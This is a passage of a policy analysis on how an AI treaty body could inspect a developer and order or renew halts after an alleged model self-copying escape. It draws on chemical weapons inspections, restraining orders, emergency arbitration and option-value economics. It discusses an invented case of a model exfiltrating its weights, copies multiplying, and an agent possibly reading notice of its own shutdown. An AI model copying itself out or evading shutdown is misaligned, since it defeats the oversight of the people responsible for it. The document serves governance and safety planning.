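| 108 hours | The team gets inside | Inspectors read the logs and transcripts |

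The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, and a preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return. If the state used every hour it was allowed, the report would arrive about 12 days after the state first heard of the inspection. If the number of copies doubled every week, it would have roughly tripled by then.

Most of the delay before entry comes from arguments about the site's boundary. If the state has already declared the site, the team must reach the boundary within 24 hours, and for most declared sites the briefing before entry can take no more than three hours. Inspectors could be inside 39 hours after the first notice, compared with 120 hours for an undeclared site. That is a good reason for an AI treaty to make developers declare in advance where they train and store their most capable models.

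Copying this order of events for AI would be a mistake, though. Loading a truck with chemicals takes time, but a large model's weights could be sent out over one fast connection in 27 minutes. At that speed, 54 copies could be sent in the 24 hours between the notice and the start of exit monitoring. The developer would have to start recording outgoing traffic as soon as it received notice, before anyone discussed which systems the inspection covered.

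### Why nobody has asked for one

Deterrence doesn't fully explain why challenge inspections have gone unused. The prospect of an inspection within days may discourage governments from hiding weapons, but governments have used chemical weapons since the convention took effect. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that about 98% of the chemical attacks in Syria's civil war have been attributed to the Assad regime. The attacks continued after Syria joined the convention in 2013, yet nobody requested a challenge inspection.

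Easier options are part of the answer. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, dealt with many early failures through quiet clarification and technical help. It avoided the phrase "non-compliance" so as not to create political animosity. The OPCW can also investigate an alleged attack, which is usually the more natural request once people have been gassed. Its team can deploy in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017).

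A challenge also carries risks for the accuser. The request must set out the suspicion and the information behind it, which may reveal an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. Nobody has made such a request, so the first would be a serious diplomatic event, and this makes every government more reluctant to make it.

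The political explanations fit the Syrian record better than deterrence does. An inspection power that can be used only when one government publicly accuses another may therefore go unused for AI as well. The treaty body should be able to start inspections itself, and some inspections should be automatic, for example whenever a developer reports losing control of a model. If inspectors had already visited a developer three times that year, a fourth visit would attract little attention.

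Published AI proposals, such as the red-lines campaign's plan for a body modelled on the IAEA, are still vague about how to get inspectors in before ordering a halt. If drafters copied the IAEA too literally, inspectors would need the suspect's agreement to visit any new location. Drafters could instead allow an inspection when the available information cannot answer an important question, which is the IAEA's threshold, and apply the deadlines used for declared chemical sites.

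### The first 48 hours at a developer

Trapp describes an inspector's task as translating a legal question into technical ones. The method must give reproducible results with known margins of error, and the criteria for interpreting them must be accepted. The OPCW's inspectors report facts, and its political bodies decide whether a state has complied.

In the invented case, the legal question is whether the model copied itself. The inspectors could start with the preserved access logs and agent transcripts, then check whether anyone had scheduled a backup or approved a replication test for that night. Meanwhile, a second team could work with the cloud provider to find out whether a model was running on the outside servers.

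Inspectors would need read-only accounts, a technician who knew how the logs worked, and private interviews with the insider and the staff on duty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposes that investigators of an AI incident examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The study of training conditions can wait, because it may explain why a model escaped but won't show whether it did.

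The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much a team can do in 48 hours. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators at first had only two days on site and went back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile account, adds that on the first two visits the investigators worked from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. The full set arrived on the third visit. Their analysis also relied on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident.

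Treaty inspectors would have a narrower job, since the question concerns one transfer on one night. But they should choose the records themselves and bring their own analysis software. If they need an AI model to read the logs, it should come from a different developer.

Access is a good way to establish an innocent explanation. If the log shows a scheduled weekly backup, and the outside servers contain only that backup, the case is nearly over. Access can also provide the evidence State A lacks that the model started the transfer. It cannot establish that no other copies exist, because the inspectors can search only the machines they know about. The inspectors should also compare the developer's logs with the cloud provider's to check for tampering.

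Testing whether the model would escape again is much less reliable than reading logs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings used. By Trapp's standard, such tests still lack accepted criteria for drawing conclusions from their results. Inspectors with two days should therefore use them to investigate what the model did.

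Even an inspection that finds no proof can considerably change the probability of a breach. Suppose that 20 of every 100 similar allegations are true. Inspectors find an innocent explanation for 60 of the 80 false ones, but wrongly accept one for 1 of the 20 true ones. Of the 39 cases left unexplained, 19 are real breaches, so the probability of a breach in an unexplained case has risen from 20% to about 49%. These figures are invented, but any inspection that clears innocent developers much more often than guilty ones will have this effect.

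### Evaluators who are already inside

If trusted outsiders already worked at the developer, an inspection could begin without travel, briefing or much of the argument about access. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping that promise. By 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)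 says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, checkpoints and monitoring systems. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but argued that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility.

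These arrangements would shorten an inspection only if evaluators could use their access to carry it out. A team studying a single training run may have no account on the machine that sent the suspicious file. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, which may be a fair rule for a research report but would be a poor one for a witness.

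A treaty could require large developers to host evaluators, and require the evaluators to answer the treaty body's written questions within, say, 12 hours. The developer could object to a question but not edit the answer. In the invented case, an evaluator with a working account could look up which process opened the weights file before inspectors arrived.

Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to accuse them, especially if the evaluators' organisation depends on developers for access. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company, according to Tom's Guide. The treaty body should therefore use embedded evaluators for quick factual answers and send its own inspectors when those answers are incomplete or much depends on them.

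### Should access need less proof than a halt?

The case for requiring less evidence for an inspection than for a halt is that inspectors can read logs without cutting off anyone's service, and what they find reduces the risk of both a mistaken halt and a late one. If the treaty body required convincing evidence of a breach before allowing an inspection, it would often be asking State A for evidence that only State B's developer has.

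The objection to inspecting first is that exposing a developer's secrets can do more lasting harm than a two-week halt. A halt can be lifted, but if an inspector learns a training method that took a year to work out and a rival hears of it, no later ruling will restore the developer's lead.

Developers take this risk seriously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Companies sometimes most want to protect the information that is most relevant to risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders could not check the evidence for them.

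The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect its secrets through managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to testing for particular banned substances, so the inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. Citizens of the accusing and accused states may not join the inspection team, and the inspectors may not keep irrelevant material.

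Logging off the computers would defeat an AI inspection, but limiting the analysis would work well. Inspectors could run an agreed search on the developer's own machines and take away only the answer, such as the name of every process that read the weights file on a given night. The IAEA's model agreement similarly lets inspectors examine sensitive designs on the state's premises without taking copies. AI inspections should not, however, adopt the rule in chemical inspections that lets the accusing state send an observer, because that observer might work closely with a competitor.

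With these protections, some but not all kinds of access should require much less evidence than a halt. Access logs and network records contain few valuable secrets, so an unanswered question backed by some specific evidence should be enough to justify inspecting them. Agent transcripts and staff interviews reveal more and should need a somewhat better reason. Rivals would most like to have the source code and training methods, so a demand for these should require nearly as much evidence as a halt. Inspectors should never take the weights away, because of the risk of theft.

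State A's traffic logs and the insider's message are enough for the first kind of access on day 0. If the developer's facility were a declared site, inspectors would reach the access logs by the second day under the convention's timetable. State B could ask them to use the search method and could keep the training code closed. If State B refused even this limited access, the treaty body could fairly give less weight to State B's denial, because State B would be withholding the records that might support it. The body should not treat the refusal as proof of an escape, since a state may have military reasons for keeping outsiders away.

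## Deciding before the developer is heard

Courts normally hear from a party before making an order against it. They can also act ex parte, making the order first and hearing the party afterwards. English courts usually make search orders this way. An ex parte order to halt an AI system is harder to defend, since it can stop a company's main business when the court has heard only from its accuser.

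### For and against a warning

One reason to act ex parte is that a warning would trigger the harm. A developer hiding an escape could wipe its logs or move the model within minutes, so the application must stay secret until the order takes effect. The other reason is lack of time, which does not require secrecy. If copies are spreading quickly, the treaty body can skip the normal hearing but still telephone the developer and give it an hour to answer.

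In an AI case, the warning might also reach the model. An agent with the kind of control over internal systems that OpenAI's agents gained in July might be able to read an email about its own shutdown. This risk is speculative, and phoning a named person would mostly avoid it.

The body can surprise a developer only once. In the invented case, the preservation order on day 0 will reveal to State B that someone suspects an escape. If State A has good reason to think that the developer would then move the model, the body has to block large transfers at the same time. The body acts through governments, so State B will usually learn of an order before its developer does, and secrecy depends on State B not warning the developer.

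The main objection to ex parte orders is that the judge hears the facts from only one side. State A can describe the large transfer, but it doesn't know the developer's backup schedule. In a five-minute call, the developer might be able to explain that the transfer was a scheduled backup.

The developer may also be the only one able to contain the model. It controls the passwords and network settings that the model could use to get out again, and its engineers know which machines the model can reach. If the body ordered a complete shutdown without asking them, the shutdown might turn off the monitoring that would detect another copy, or erase working memory that still held clues about where the first copy went.

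### Temporary restraining orders

In US federal courts, the usual ex parte order is a temporary restraining order. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65*, which closely follows the ordinary federal rule, sets two conditions for issuing one without notice. The applicant must swear to specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. Its lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require notice.

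Judges dislike issuing an order without at least phoning the other side, as the Second Circuit made clear in *Emery Air Freight Corp. v. Local Union 295* (1971). But in a 1979 case about counterfeit Vuitton goods, the same court accepted that this is sometimes justified, because a seller who was warned could quickly pass the goods on to someone else.

The order must state the date and hour it was issued, describe the injury and explain why the judge issued it without notifying the other side. It lasts 14 days at most. The judge can extend it for up to the same period for good cause, but a longer extension requires the other side's consent. A court can therefore restrain someone for about four weeks without a full hearing.

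The restrained party does not have to wait that long. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the court must hold a hearing on a longer order at the earliest possible time, ahead of almost all its other business. The restrained party can also ask the court to lift or change the order on two days' notice, or less if the court allows.

The longer order is a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the trial. A court can grant one only after giving the other side notice. The applicant generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the injunction is fair to both sides and in the public interest. The losing side can usually appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, but not a restraining order. Florida's motion against OpenAI asks for the state-court equivalent of a preliminary injunction.

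An ex parte order has to be brief because delay alone can do lasting harm. In *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Flight Engineers' International Association Paa Chapter*, a 1962 case, the judges observed that a union may have a perfect right to strike and may have picked an especially good moment. A court that blocks the strike until that moment passes can destroy the right without ruling on it. An AI developer could similarly lose a launch date or a large contract while an order is in force.

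The order also has to expire automatically. In *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters* (1974), employers tried to enforce a restraining order against a union that went on strike months after it was issued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the union could reasonably assume the order had expired, because no judge had clearly replaced it with a longer one. An AI developer should likewise be able to tell from the date whether a halt still applies.

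State A would struggle to get a restraining order in the invented case because the insider has not given a sworn statement and the traffic logs do not show that further harm is imminent. The application would be much stronger with that statement and proof that the receiving machines had forwarded similar files.

### Emergency arbitrators

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to let someone they have chosen decide their dispute. Assembling a full tribunal can take months, so the main arbitration institutions will quickly appoint an emergency arbitrator to rule on urgent requests in the meantime.

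The rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) and the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm show how fast this can be.

| | Order without notice? | Time to appoint the arbitrator | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, rules of June 2026 | Yes | About 2 days | 15 days |
| SIAC, rules of January 2025 | Yes | 24 hours | 24 hours for an order without notice, 14 days for a full decision |
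| SCC | No | 24 hours | 5 days |

An ICC emergency arbitrator can now, without notice, make a preliminary order telling a party not to frustrate the purpose of the application, for instance by destroying evidence (ICC, 2026). The arbitrator must then immediately give the other parties a reasonable opportunity to respond, and can change or revoke the order. According to *ICC 2026 Rules*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, SIAC is the only other major institution that allows such orders without notice.

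SIAC's *Arbitration Rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre* (2025) are stricter about what happens after the order is made. Within 12 hours of the order being sent, the applicant must send the other parties all the case papers and an account of anything it said to the arbitrator. It must also certify that it has done so, or explain how it tried. If it neither certifies nor explains, the order lapses three days after the arbitrator made it. Otherwise the order lapses after 14 days, unless the arbitrator has heard all the parties and replaced it.

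The SCC Arbitration Institute's *Emergency Arbitrator Decisions Rendered 2015-2016* (2024) states that an arbitrator cannot grant interim measures ex parte, and the institute still notifies the other side of every application as soon as it arrives. Even with notice, the process is fast. Lowther and Hummelmose (2026), in *SCC Practice Note*, report that decisions in 2023–2025 took 5.3 days on average after the arbitrator received the case. Arbitrators fully granted only two of 11 applications and partly granted three.

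Hearing both sides within a week is therefore realistic, even in a complicated case. In one investment dispute, the parties filed 115 pages of argument and 132 factual exhibits before the emergency award. If the number of copies of a model doubled every week, it would grow 1.8-fold in the six days the SCC allows for appointment and decision, and 5.4-fold in the ICC's 17 days.

### The UNCITRAL model

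UNCITRAL's Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a text that countries can copy into their own law, has included a similar preliminary order since 2006. Under Article 17B, a party can request both an interim measure and a preliminary order without telling the other side. The tribunal can grant the preliminary order if it considers that telling the other side first risks defeating the measure's purpose. It must also find that the applicant has a reasonable possibility of winning and that refusing the order would likely cause harm that damages could not adequately repair. That harm must substantially outweigh the harm that granting the order would likely cause the other side.

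Article 17C then requires the tribunal to notify all parties at once and pass on all its communications with the applicant, including oral ones. The other side can present its case at the earliest practicable time. The preliminary order expires after 20 days, though the tribunal can replace it with an interim measure once it has heard both sides. The parties must obey the preliminary order, but no court will enforce it.

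A preliminary order is meant only to keep things as they are until the tribunal can hear the main request. It is well suited to preventing a developer from deleting logs or moving weights. It is less suited to halting the system completely, unless merely running the model would defeat the measure the applicant wants.

### When would an arbitration clause bind a developer?

Arbitrators have power only over parties that have agreed to arbitrate. Under the Model Law, the agreement must concern a defined legal relationship, so a developer's contract with a cloud provider would not let a foreign government bring a claim over an escaped model. The invented treaty is between State A and State B, and the developer has not signed it.

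The ICC's new rules go slightly further. The president of its arbitration court can let an application proceed against a company that did not sign the arbitration clause, if satisfied that an agreement binding the company may exist. This might cover a subsidiary that runs a model under its parent's contract. State A would still need to identify such an agreement, and A&O Shearman notes that an arbitration clause in an investment treaty is not enough.

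A government that buys a model could solve this with a contract clause that lets an emergency arbitrator order the developer to preserve logs or disconnect that government's installation. Alternatively, State B could require every large developer to sign an arbitration agreement before training a frontier model, and the treaty's other members would be entitled to invoke the agreement.

Arbitration is a poor way to order a full halt. In a recent SCC case, an applicant tried to stop the other party from contracting with other customers for a product. The arbitrator dismissed the request for lack of irreparable harm, but noted that a fair decision would have to weigh the interests of those customers, who were not part of the case. Halting a popular model could affect millions of people outside the case. A&O Shearman doubts that national courts will enforce the ICC's preliminary orders, though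 a tribunal could later hold disobedience against the company or make it pay costs. The treaty body would do better to copy the arbitrators' deadlines than to ask an arbitrator to order a halt.

### What due process requires

A US agency that halted a model would also have to satisfy the Constitution, which forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law. The leading case on when a hearing must come first is *Mathews v. Eldridge*, from 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire, and he argued that it owed him a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing three factors:

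1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

The Court thought medical reports were usually reliable enough for a first decision. Eldridge could have a full hearing later and receive back pay if he won.

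The Court has also allowed the government to stop a business before hearing from it. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal officials order a mine to stop work immediately if it endangered the public. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The Court accepted that any emergency power carries some risk of error.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows that a state can lose if the later hearing is too slow. New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court accepted that the state could act on the test before hearing him, but ruled against the state because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone had to decide his challenge.

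The Court accepted a much longer wait in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). A federal bank regulator had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him, and the law allowed up to 90 days for a hearing and decision. The Court relied partly on the indictment, because a body independent of the regulator had already found probable cause.

In all three cases, the official had an inspection, a laboratory result or an indictment to act on, but an AI regulator might have only an untested complaint.

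The first *Mathews* factor favours the developer, but not overwhelmingly. A halt could drive away customers whom no later ruling would bring back, whereas Eldridge could recover the money he had missed. But a large company can usually survive a few days offline, and the Court considers the length of a loss as well as its severity. A short block on large transfers would barely affect the developer.

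The second factor favours hearing from the developer first. Medical files follow a familiar format, but traffic logs from an alleged escape have several innocent explanations. Much also depends on whether the insider is telling the truth, which is the sort of question hearings are most useful for settling. The developer has to know the allegation to answer it properly, and Anthropic did not learn it from the unexplained letter it received in June.

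The third factor depends on how fast the copies multiply. During a two-hour telephone hearing, the number of copies would grow by about 0.8% if it doubled every week and by about 6% if it doubled every day. If every copy produced another every 54 minutes, the pace in Palisade Research's laboratory demonstration, the number would grow almost fivefold.

Delaying an order for a telephone hearing does very little harm unless copies of the model are doubling within hours. A body that wants to halt a model without a hearing should have specific evidence of copying this fast, or specific evidence that a warning would lead someone to destroy evidence or move the model. The severity of the alleged harm does not by itself justify skipping the hearing.

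### A procedure for the treaty body

The Model Law contains the most important safeguard for an absent developer. Under Article 17F, the applicant must disclose everything likely to be relevant to the decision and keep doing so until the other side has had a chance to answer. State A would have to hand over the complete traffic logs, not just those from the suspicious night. It would also have to disclose anything it had paid or promised the insider and any innocent explanation it knew about. If State A left out something important, the treaty body could lift the order for that reason alone.

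An on-call judge is unlikely to know how a checkpoint works, so the treaty body also needs a technical expert on call. The SCC already monitors its emergency inbox on evenings and weekends all year. The expert should be independent of both sides and explain in writing what else could account for the evidence and what the proposed order would switch off. The developer should receive this explanation with the other papers so that it can correct any errors.

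The order should be the narrowest one that would contain the danger. In the invented case, that could be the block on large transfers. The order should also leave the developer free to run whatever it needs to find and remove copies. An SCC arbitrator recently ordered a Russian company to stop using ten of a Danish company's trademarks, and found this proportionate partly because the Russian company could keep selling similar products under other brands.

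The timetable below is a proposal for the invented case. The preservation order would follow a separate schedule because it should last until the body lifts it.

| Latest time | What happens | What State A must show for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | State A files its sworn facts and full logs, and the body orders preservation | |
| Hour 3 | The expert reports, and the duty judge telephones State B and the developer unless a warning would cause harm | |
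| Hour 6 | The judge decides whether to block transfers or order a halt | Adequate evidence of a breach, and a danger that cannot wait three days |
| Hour 18 | State B and the developer have received all the papers | |
| Hour 48 | Inspectors begin reading the access logs | |
| Hour 72 | Three different judges hear both sides, and the first order lapses unless they renew it | Evidence that is still adequate after the developer's answer |
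| Day 14 | The first renewal lapses | A breach that is more likely than not |
| Day 28 | The second renewal lapses | Strong evidence, such as a transcript of the model issuing the copying command |

Any further renewal would last at most 28 days and again require strong evidence. The longer the halt lasts, the stronger the evidence should have to be, because the halt does more harm and inspectors have had more time to gather evidence. A suspicion that was reasonable on day 0 is much weaker on day 28 if inspectors have read every log and found nothing to support it.

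A guilty developer could try to exploit this by withholding its records until State A missed the next threshold. So while State B or its developer refuses access, the body should be able to renew an order on the evidence that justified it last time, unless the developer has shown that the records never existed or that an ordinary fault destroyed them.

The developer should not have to wait for a halt to expire if it can clear itself sooner. It could apply to lift the halt at any time and receive an answer within 24 hours. Proof that the transfer was only a backup would normally be enough. If the developer's explanation accounted for only part of the evidence, the body could restore customers' access but keep transfers blocked.

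On State A's present evidence, the body has good reason to order preservation without warning State B's developer, since the logs could be lost after a warning. It should telephone the developer before ordering anything more, because State A has filed nothing to show that the copies are doubling within hours or that the developer would use a warning to move the model.

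## Weighing a mistaken halt against a late one

Even after hearing both sides, the treaty body may not know whether the model copied itself. It must then choose whether to risk a mistaken halt or a late one. American judges face the same choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, and one of them expressed it as a formula.

### The courts' formula

In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf argued that a court deciding on an injunction should minimise the irreparable harm its own error might cause. Judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this idea into algebra. A judge should grant the injunction only if

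P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. H<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and H<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. If the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning, for example, the judge multiplies the plaintiff's harm by 0.4 and the defendant's by 0.6, and compares the results.

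In the case, a manufacturer of surgical staplers had tried to drop its American distributor, and an injunction made it keep the distributor until trial. Posner's court upheld the injunction. Posner added that harm to third parties also counts, whichever side it falls on.

Posner's P is the chance of winning, which may differ from the chance that a breach occurred. If a developer had wiped its logs, State A would be less likely to win, so P would be lower, but an escape would be no less likely. The treaty body should therefore estimate the chance that a breach occurred.

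Linda Mullenix attacked Posner's whole approach in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, calling it "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner had conceded that judges usually can't quantify these factors, and said he was only restating the existing test concisely. Mullenix's objection is stronger for AI than for staplers, since nobody has measured the harm an escaped model would do. But a judge who refuses to use numbers still has to weigh the same harms, and using numbers at least makes clear which guess the decision depends on.

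Another weakness of the formula for this purpose is that it treats P as fixed at the hearing and assumes that a trial will eventually reveal who was right. A halt can also give inspectors time to find out, and that time is more valuable if they are likely to succeed.

### What a halt can teach

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed a red line. If it has and it keeps running, it will cause an irreversible loss of 40 units. The programme is worth 10 units to everyone who benefits from it, and a short halt would cause a loss of 1 unit. These figures are invented.

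| Choice | Cost if no breach (95%) | Cost if breach (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Stop for good | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Halt, learn the truth, then choose | 1 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Halt, with a 50% chance of learning the truth | 1 | 26 | 2.25 |

In the third row, the body loses 1 by halting and gives up the programme only if there was a breach. Halting has the lowest expected loss, even though a breach is very unlikely. In the fourth row, the inquiry settles the matter only half the time. When it fails, the body lets the model run, because running has an expected loss of 2 and stopping for good has a loss of 10. Halting now has a higher expected loss than doing nothing. The two are equal when the inquiry has a two-thirds chance of success.

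Posner's formula does not distinguish between the last two rows. If the harm from granting the order is 1, the comparison is 2.0 against 0.95, which favours the halt in both rows. If the judge expects the halt to become permanent and sets that harm at 10, the comparison is 2.0 against 9.5, which favours refusal.

Economists call the missing element quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the idea to two papers from 1974, one by Claude Henry and the other by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered whether to develop land when the decision could not be undone. If a developer builds on a wilderness this year, anything learned about it next year comes too late to change the decision, whereas land left alone can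 still be built on later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives waiting an extra value even for someone who does not mind risk.

In the example, the loss from a halt with no inquiry would be 3.0, with 1 from the halt and 2.0 from letting the model run afterwards. With a perfect inquiry, the loss is 1.5. The quasi-option value is the difference, 1.5, and the halt is worth ordering because this value exceeds the loss of 1 from the halt itself.

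All of that value comes from the inquiry. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, makes a similar distinction. A company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, while one that pays for a small pilot does learn. A treaty body that halts an AI model without sending inspectors is like the company that waits.

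### What has to go right

The example generously assumes that a halt always works, that the full loss would occur before the inquiry ended if the model kept running, that the inquiry is never wrong, and that a halted programme resumes undamaged.

The first two assumptions can be relaxed with a slightly longer rule. A halt beats letting the model run while inspectors work if

p × e × s × q × (L − V) > c

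- p is the probability of a breach.
- e is the chance that the halt would work.
- s is the chance that a real breach would do its lasting damage before the inquiry ended.
- q is the chance that the inquiry would settle the matter.
- L − V is the loss avoided minus the value of the programme given up, here 40 − 10 = 30.
- c is the cost of the halt.

The rule treats the chances as independent and applies when the body would otherwise let the model run. With e, s and q all at 100%, the left side is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and the halt is justified. With each at 90%, it is about 1.09, and the halt is barely justified. With each at 85%, it is about 0.92, and the halt is no longer justified, even though all three estimates are still fairly optimistic.

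The result is just as sensitive to p, the probability of a breach. With everything else perfect, the halt breaks even at p = 3.3%. Nobody could tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance by looking at State A's traffic logs, so the body should be wary of any halt that depends on the difference.

The body can estimate s from how fast the copies are spreading. If they spread slowly, inspectors can read the logs while customers keep using the model, and a halt gains little.

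In the invented case, e may be the lowest of the three because a halt would not stop copies already on outside servers. Blocking large transfers would not stop those copies either, but if the block cost 0.1 instead of 1, it would be worth ordering even with a 7% chance of working.

### When learning does not favour caution

The prospect of learning more later tends to favour the more flexible choice, which economists call the irreversibility effect. It holds reliably when the choice is all or nothing. But a regulator can also let a programme grow a little or a lot, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some earlier conclusions need modifying when many levels are possible.

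In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a sufficient condition for the prospect of better information to favour less expansion now. The condition is met if the value of slightly more expansion today, graphed against what the regulator might believe tomorrow, curves downwards. The prospect of better information favours more expansion now if the graph curves upwards.

This made the effect look fragile until *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) found that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. It fails when people strongly prefer steady benefits to giving up some now for more later. A hospital that relies on a model every day is in roughly that position, since a safer service next month does not make up for having none this week. An exemption like the one for patients in a suspended drug trial would deal with the problem better than refusing the halt.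 An earlier version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, gives a condition that is easier to apply. The effect holds if information becomes more valuable as one's position becomes more flexible.

The greater difficulty is that a halt can also do irreversible damage. Building on a wilderness is permanent and a decision to wait can be reversed, but a halted AI company may never regain its lead or the engineers it loses to competitors. In the example, the halt loses its advantage if it has about a 5% chance of permanently ruining an innocent programme. A chance of that size is plausible, since the Cruise suspension contributed to lasting damage.

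A halt can also reduce safety. Security teams may be using the model to find security flaws in their own systems before attackers do, and safety researchers may need it for experiments. The order should exempt this work if the developer can do it on machines with no outside connection.

### Economic models of slowing AI

The best-known economic case for adopting AI slowly is Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, AI may cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The best policy in the model is to start with the least dangerous uses and speed up adoption as confidence grows.

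In one worked example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years if it is. Half of the sectors using AI could not stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when AI raises growth more because its potential damage grows with its abilities. Its benefits also lie so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

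These results support gradual adoption across an economy, which is quite different from halting one AI system. In the economic model, society learns simply because time passes without a disaster. On the example's figures, 20 uneventful years would reduce the chance of disaster from 20% to about 8%, but one uneventful month would reduce it only to 19.9%. Society would therefore learn almost nothing just by waiting during a month's halt, so the halt's value again depends on what inspectors find.

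In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) models harms that come to light only when people use the technology and are easier to spot when use is wider. Suppose the harm would be four times the benefit, adoption is reversible, and the future counts as much as the present. A planner who can't learn from use should then adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Learning from use raises that limit to 40%, because the planner can accept an expected loss at first and withdraw the technology if it proves harmful.

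Irreversibility weakens this result. Gans found that a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should then hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic planner might still adopt a little to learn. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate article, he recommended small-scale experiments over a pause.

Which model fits a halt depends on what the treaty body needs to know. Inspectors can use preserved logs to determine whether the AI system copied itself on a particular night, even with the system switched off. It is harder to determine that way whether the system would do so again. A limited release under close monitoring might reveal more, but it is a reckless way to study an escape that nobody could reverse.

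In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combined both kinds of learning. In their model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Limiting expansion now preserves the option of halting later. The result assumes that the regulator can measure expansion and enforce the cap. A treaty body could apply this by letting a developer keep serving its current customers but not start a larger training run until inspectors report.

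Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studied longer pauses and separated the danger of running a model from the danger of building a stronger one. Pausing development removes only the second danger. His scenario takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development. Near the end of that period, the two dangers are equally large. In this scenario, a company could stop training for a month, keep its model running, and still face a more than 40% chance of catastrophe that month. An order to stop training would be nearly useless against a model already dangerous to run.

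In Gan's scenario, the company can cut the total risk to 8% by spending a year on nothing but safety research and then developing at the original pace while continuing that research. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, but the loss is concentrated at the start, and they get no service for 30 months. The result also depends on safety research being at least 69% as productive as in the scenario. Gan does not present any of these numbers as estimates, and other forecasters put the risk of catastrophe far lower. His more useful finding for a halt is that a company that moves its research computers to safety work during a pause learns about four times as fast as it does when all its computers serve customers.

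### Tiny chances of enormous losses

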